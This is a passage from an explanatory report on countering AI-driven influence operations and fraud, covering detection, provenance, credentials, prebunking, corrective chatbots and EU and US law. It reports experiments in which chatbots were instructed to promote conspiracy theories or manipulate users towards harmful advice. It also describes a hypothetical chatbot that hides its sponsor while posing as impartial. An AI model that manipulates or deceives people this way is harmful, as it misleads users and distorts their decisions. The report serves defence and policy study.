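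Even an accurate detector of fake accounts can flag mostly innocent people. Suppose a platform has 100,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are fake, and its detector catches 90% of the fakes but flags 2% of the real accounts. It would flag 900 fake accounts and 1,980 real ones.

Fake accounts flagged = 1,000 × 0.90 = 900

Real accounts flagged = 99,000 × 0.02 = 1,980

More than two-thirds of the flagged accounts belong to real people, so the platform can't safely ban them all without further checks. Schroeder and colleagues suggest optional "AI shields", which would label suspicious posts and let each user decide whether to hide them. Wrong labels would do less damage than wrong bans, though a swarm could abuse the system by reporting its human opponents as bots.

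They also want regulators to require monitoring and outside audits, but acknowledge that a government could use such powers to punish platforms it dislikes.

#### Records of origin

Content provenance means attaching a record of where the file came from to the file itself. A camera or image generator writes the record and signs it with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether the file has changed since.

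California's AI Transparency Act, in force since 2 August 2026, requires large AI companies to put such information in the images their tools generate and to offer free detection tools. However, it doesn't require them to make the information readable by other companies' tools, so ChatGPT, for example, may not be able to read the mark in an image from Gemini.

Many people will ask a chatbot whether a picture is real. The Brennan Center's researchers did this with their fakes, and most chatbots answered wrongly, even about images they had generated. Some credited the fakes to real photographers. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most chatbots still weren't checking for the new labels after the Californian law took effect. Norden told Hendrix that only Gemini read them, and that this improved its answers. Gemini also gave less confident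 answers, telling users what the label showed and advising them to check other sources.

A picture without a signed provenance record may be real or AI-generated, because screenshots usually remove the record and someone running an open-weight image generator can choose not to add one. A valid record also doesn't guarantee that a picture's caption is true. Provenance is more useful to honest people who want to prove that their evidence is real. If the photographer at Kamala Harris's Detroit rally had used a camera that signed its pictures, anyone could have checked the claim that AI had created the crowd.

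#### Proof that an account belongs to a person

Platforms could make fake crowds harder to create by requiring proof of personhood. In a 2024 proposal for "personhood credentials", a trusted organisation checks that someone is a real person and gives them a digital credential. The holder can use cryptography to prove to a website that they have a credential without revealing their name. Since each person gets only one, someone running a thousand fake accounts would need a thousand real people.

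People willing to rent out their credentials may not be hard to find, because many would do it for a few dollars. A credential also can't show who wrote a post, so its holder could let an AI write everything. Requiring credentials would exclude some genuine users, including people without documents and dissidents who don't trust any organisation their government might control. A town forum could probably ask members for proof that they live locally, but a global platform would find it much harder to check its users.

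#### Sharing information

Influence operations use many services, and each company sees only the activity on its own. OpenAI could connect the attack on Takaichi to posts on X and Pixiv because its user had named a hashtag. When companies and governments share such clues, a discovery on one service can expose accounts on others.

In the United States, this cooperation weakened before the 2026 midterms. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, had helped election officials share information about threats with companies and national security staff, but Norden told Hendrix that much of this infrastructure had disappeared within a year and a half. He said money alone wouldn't restore it, because many officials no longer trust the federal government and the people they used to work with have left. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta,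 2026) also reports weaker cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry.

Companies' public commitments have faded too. In 2024, many signed an accord in Munich promising to protect elections from deceptive AI. Norden said that the accord's website seemed to have disappeared and that he knew of no recent reports on whether companies had kept their promises.

Norden also said the states had made up for some of the lost federal help. With less information sharing, investigators may have discovered fewer operations, so the lack of any known effect on the midterm results doesn't show that the cuts were harmless.

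### Before the money leaves

A company can protect itself against impersonation by requiring staff to call the person who requested an unusual payment before making it, using a number they already have. If the Arup employee had called the chief financial officer's usual number, the call would probably have reached the real officer. The check doesn't rely on anyone spotting a deepfake, so better deepfakes won't defeat it. It fails if staff use a number supplied by the fraudster, or if they are too afraid of annoying the boss to call.

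Since October 2024, British banks have also been able to delay a payment for up to three extra days if they have good reason to suspect fraud. This gives the victim time to calm down or talk to a relative, and the bank time to investigate the receiving account. The Arup transfers were spread over a week, so even a delay of a few days could have saved some of the money.

Delays also hold up legitimate payments, such as a deposit on a house. They work less well against romance fraud, because a victim who trusts the scammer may still want to pay when the delay ends. Scammers often coach victims on what to tell the bank, and the small early payments in a scam like Date Bait might not look unusual.

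### In front of the audience

Readers can still resist a message that reaches them. The simplest aid is a label that identifies AI-written text. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written policy arguments, some with a label identifying the author as an AI, and found that the label didn't make the arguments less persuasive. That is unsurprising if people are responding to the arguments themselves. Labels are still worth having because people have a right to know who is talking to them, but they don't replace rebutting false arguments.

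#### Warnings in advance

Prebunking means warning people about a false claim or a common trick before they encounter it. In August 2024, Mitchell Linegar and colleagues tested AI-assisted warnings about election myths on 4,293 registered American voters. The warnings reduced belief in the myths for at least a week. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (2026), by the same team, compares articles with chatbot conversations.

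Warning people about a rumour in advance requires predicting it, which is easier when rumours recur. Claims about rigged machines and suspicious late ballots return at every American election, as Norden pointed out, and Storm-1516 reused its false abuse accusation against Tim Walz to target James Talarico. But a warning that named Talarico as the next target would itself have spread the accusation, and a general warning about false abuse claims might lead people to dismiss a real victim.

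#### AI that corrects false beliefs

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published an experiment that made many researchers more hopeful about AI persuasion. They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to each person's reasons over three rounds of conversation. On average, belief in the theory fell by about a fifth, and around a quarter of the believers ended up below the midpoint of the belief scale. The effect was just as large two months later.

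A professional fact-checker reviewed 128 of the AI's claims and found that 99.2% were true and the rest misleading. These claims were far more accurate than those in Hackenburg's political experiments, perhaps because there is plenty of good evidence against well-known conspiracy theories.

The researchers had told the AI to argue against the theories, so the result doesn't show that AI persuasion favours truth. In a study released in 2026, Costello and another team tested the opposite instruction on 2,724 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. GPT-4o argued for the theory with some participants and against it with others. A version without its usual safeguards raised belief about as much as it lowered it, and the standard version did almost the same. Participants also rated the AI more favourably when it promoted the theory.

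When researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. A later conversation that corrected the false claims also undid the damage. Requiring accuracy therefore favors true claims, but an operator who controls the instructions can leave that requirement out.

People who use ordinary chatbots depend on the instructions and training chosen by providers, which have mostly worked well against familiar election myths. Brennan Center researchers posed as people sympathetic to conspiracy theories and repeatedly pressed six chatbots to agree, but none did. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) likewise found that no model affirmed misleading election claims more than 4% of the time. Gemini and Meta's Muse Spark gave vague or hedged answers much more often, in 18% and 22% of cases.

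The chatbots were less reliable on details. Half of the answers in the Brennan Center's study contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. For example, Claude correctly explained why bribing one election worker couldn't rig an election, but wrongly added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reports that chatbots gave people wrong facts about voting and recommended candidates.

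New falsehoods are harder to guard against, because there is often little reliable information about them. Publishing a correction doesn't always help. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, got misinformation from several models both before and after it published articles on the claims.

Corrective chatbots also help only people who use them, and few Americans consulted one about the midterms. Costello's participants were paid to talk to a chatbot, but outside a study, people who are certain of a false claim may be the least likely to check it.

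#### Showing people the tactics

An interface can instead reveal manipulation as it happens. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, people using an ordinary chat window moved 15.3 points towards a harmful belief on a 0–100 scale after seven to ten messages. Those using the interface, called DISARM, moved 3.3 points.

The chatbot, which ran on a Gemini model, steered each person towards bad advice on a subject they had chosen, such as risky decisions about money. After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM displayed a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative and began tagging suspicious replies as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Users who clicked a tag saw the manipulative phrase, an explanation of how it might work on them, and the hidden motive behind it.

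This worked only because the chatbot wrote down which tactic and motive it would use before each reply, and DISARM read that plan. A real manipulator wouldn't provide one. When the researchers tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with either. Protecting people from a hostile chatbot would require a much better detector.

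The experiment also didn't include an honest chatbot. A warning that makes people resist bad advice might make them resist good advice too, particularly if a faulty detector triggers the warning. DISARM lowered people's opinion of the chatbot's ethics and intentions more than it lowered their willingness to follow the chatbot's advice.

### In law

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort behaviour and cause significant harm. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act also bans AI systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

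Suppose the high street town is in the EU, and a regulator pursues the shopping centre over its secret chatbot, which told residents only true facts. The regulator would have to prove four things:

1. **The shopping centre put the AI system into service or used it.** Payment records could show this.
2. **The technique was manipulative or deceptive.** The chatbot posed as an impartial adviser and hid its sponsor. The shopping centre would reply that every fact was true.
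3. **It distorted people's decisions.** The technique must have had the aim or effect of "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", and led them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. Voting is secret, so the regulator would have to rely on residents' own accounts or on an experiment showing an average effect.
4. **It caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to.** Harm to other people counts, so the regulator could point to shopkeepers who lost their businesses. But the Act's preamble mainly discusses damage to health and finances, and doesn't make clear whether a distorted vote is itself a harm.

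The case would probably fail on the third or fourth point, even though the chatbot misled residents about who was speaking. A case against the man who used a chatbot to win the widow's trust would be much stronger, because she lost money she would never have sent if she had known the truth. But fraud was already a crime, and the difficulty is finding him.

The Act's disclosure duties are easier to enforce because the regulator doesn't have to prove harm. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI, unless that is obvious, and to disclose deepfakes. Generators must also mark their output in a form that machines can detect, though lawmakers gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. The shopping centre could satisfy the chatbot rule with the words "AI assistant", without naming itself.

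#### American deepfake laws

American states have focused on election deepfakes. Sixteen states passed AI legislation in 2024, according to *'Not the AI election'* (Tuquero, 2024). These laws must satisfy the First Amendment, which protects satire and much false political speech.

A federal judge, John Mendez, struck down two California laws against deceptive election content. The first let people sue over materially deceptive content, including some parody that lacked a prominent label. Christopher Kohls challenged it after making a parody advertisement that imitated Kamala Harris's voice. The required label would have filled his whole screen. Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel", and struck it down in August 2025. The second law required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes. Mendez struck it down because federal law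 generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

A narrower law might survive a court challenge if it covered only lies that cause a specific harm, such as telling voters the wrong election date. The law can also target other parts of a deception. After the fake Biden calls, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that restrictions on artificial voices in robocalls applied to AI voices. But it fined Steve Kramer for using a false caller ID to mislead people, which was illegal whether or not the voice came from AI.
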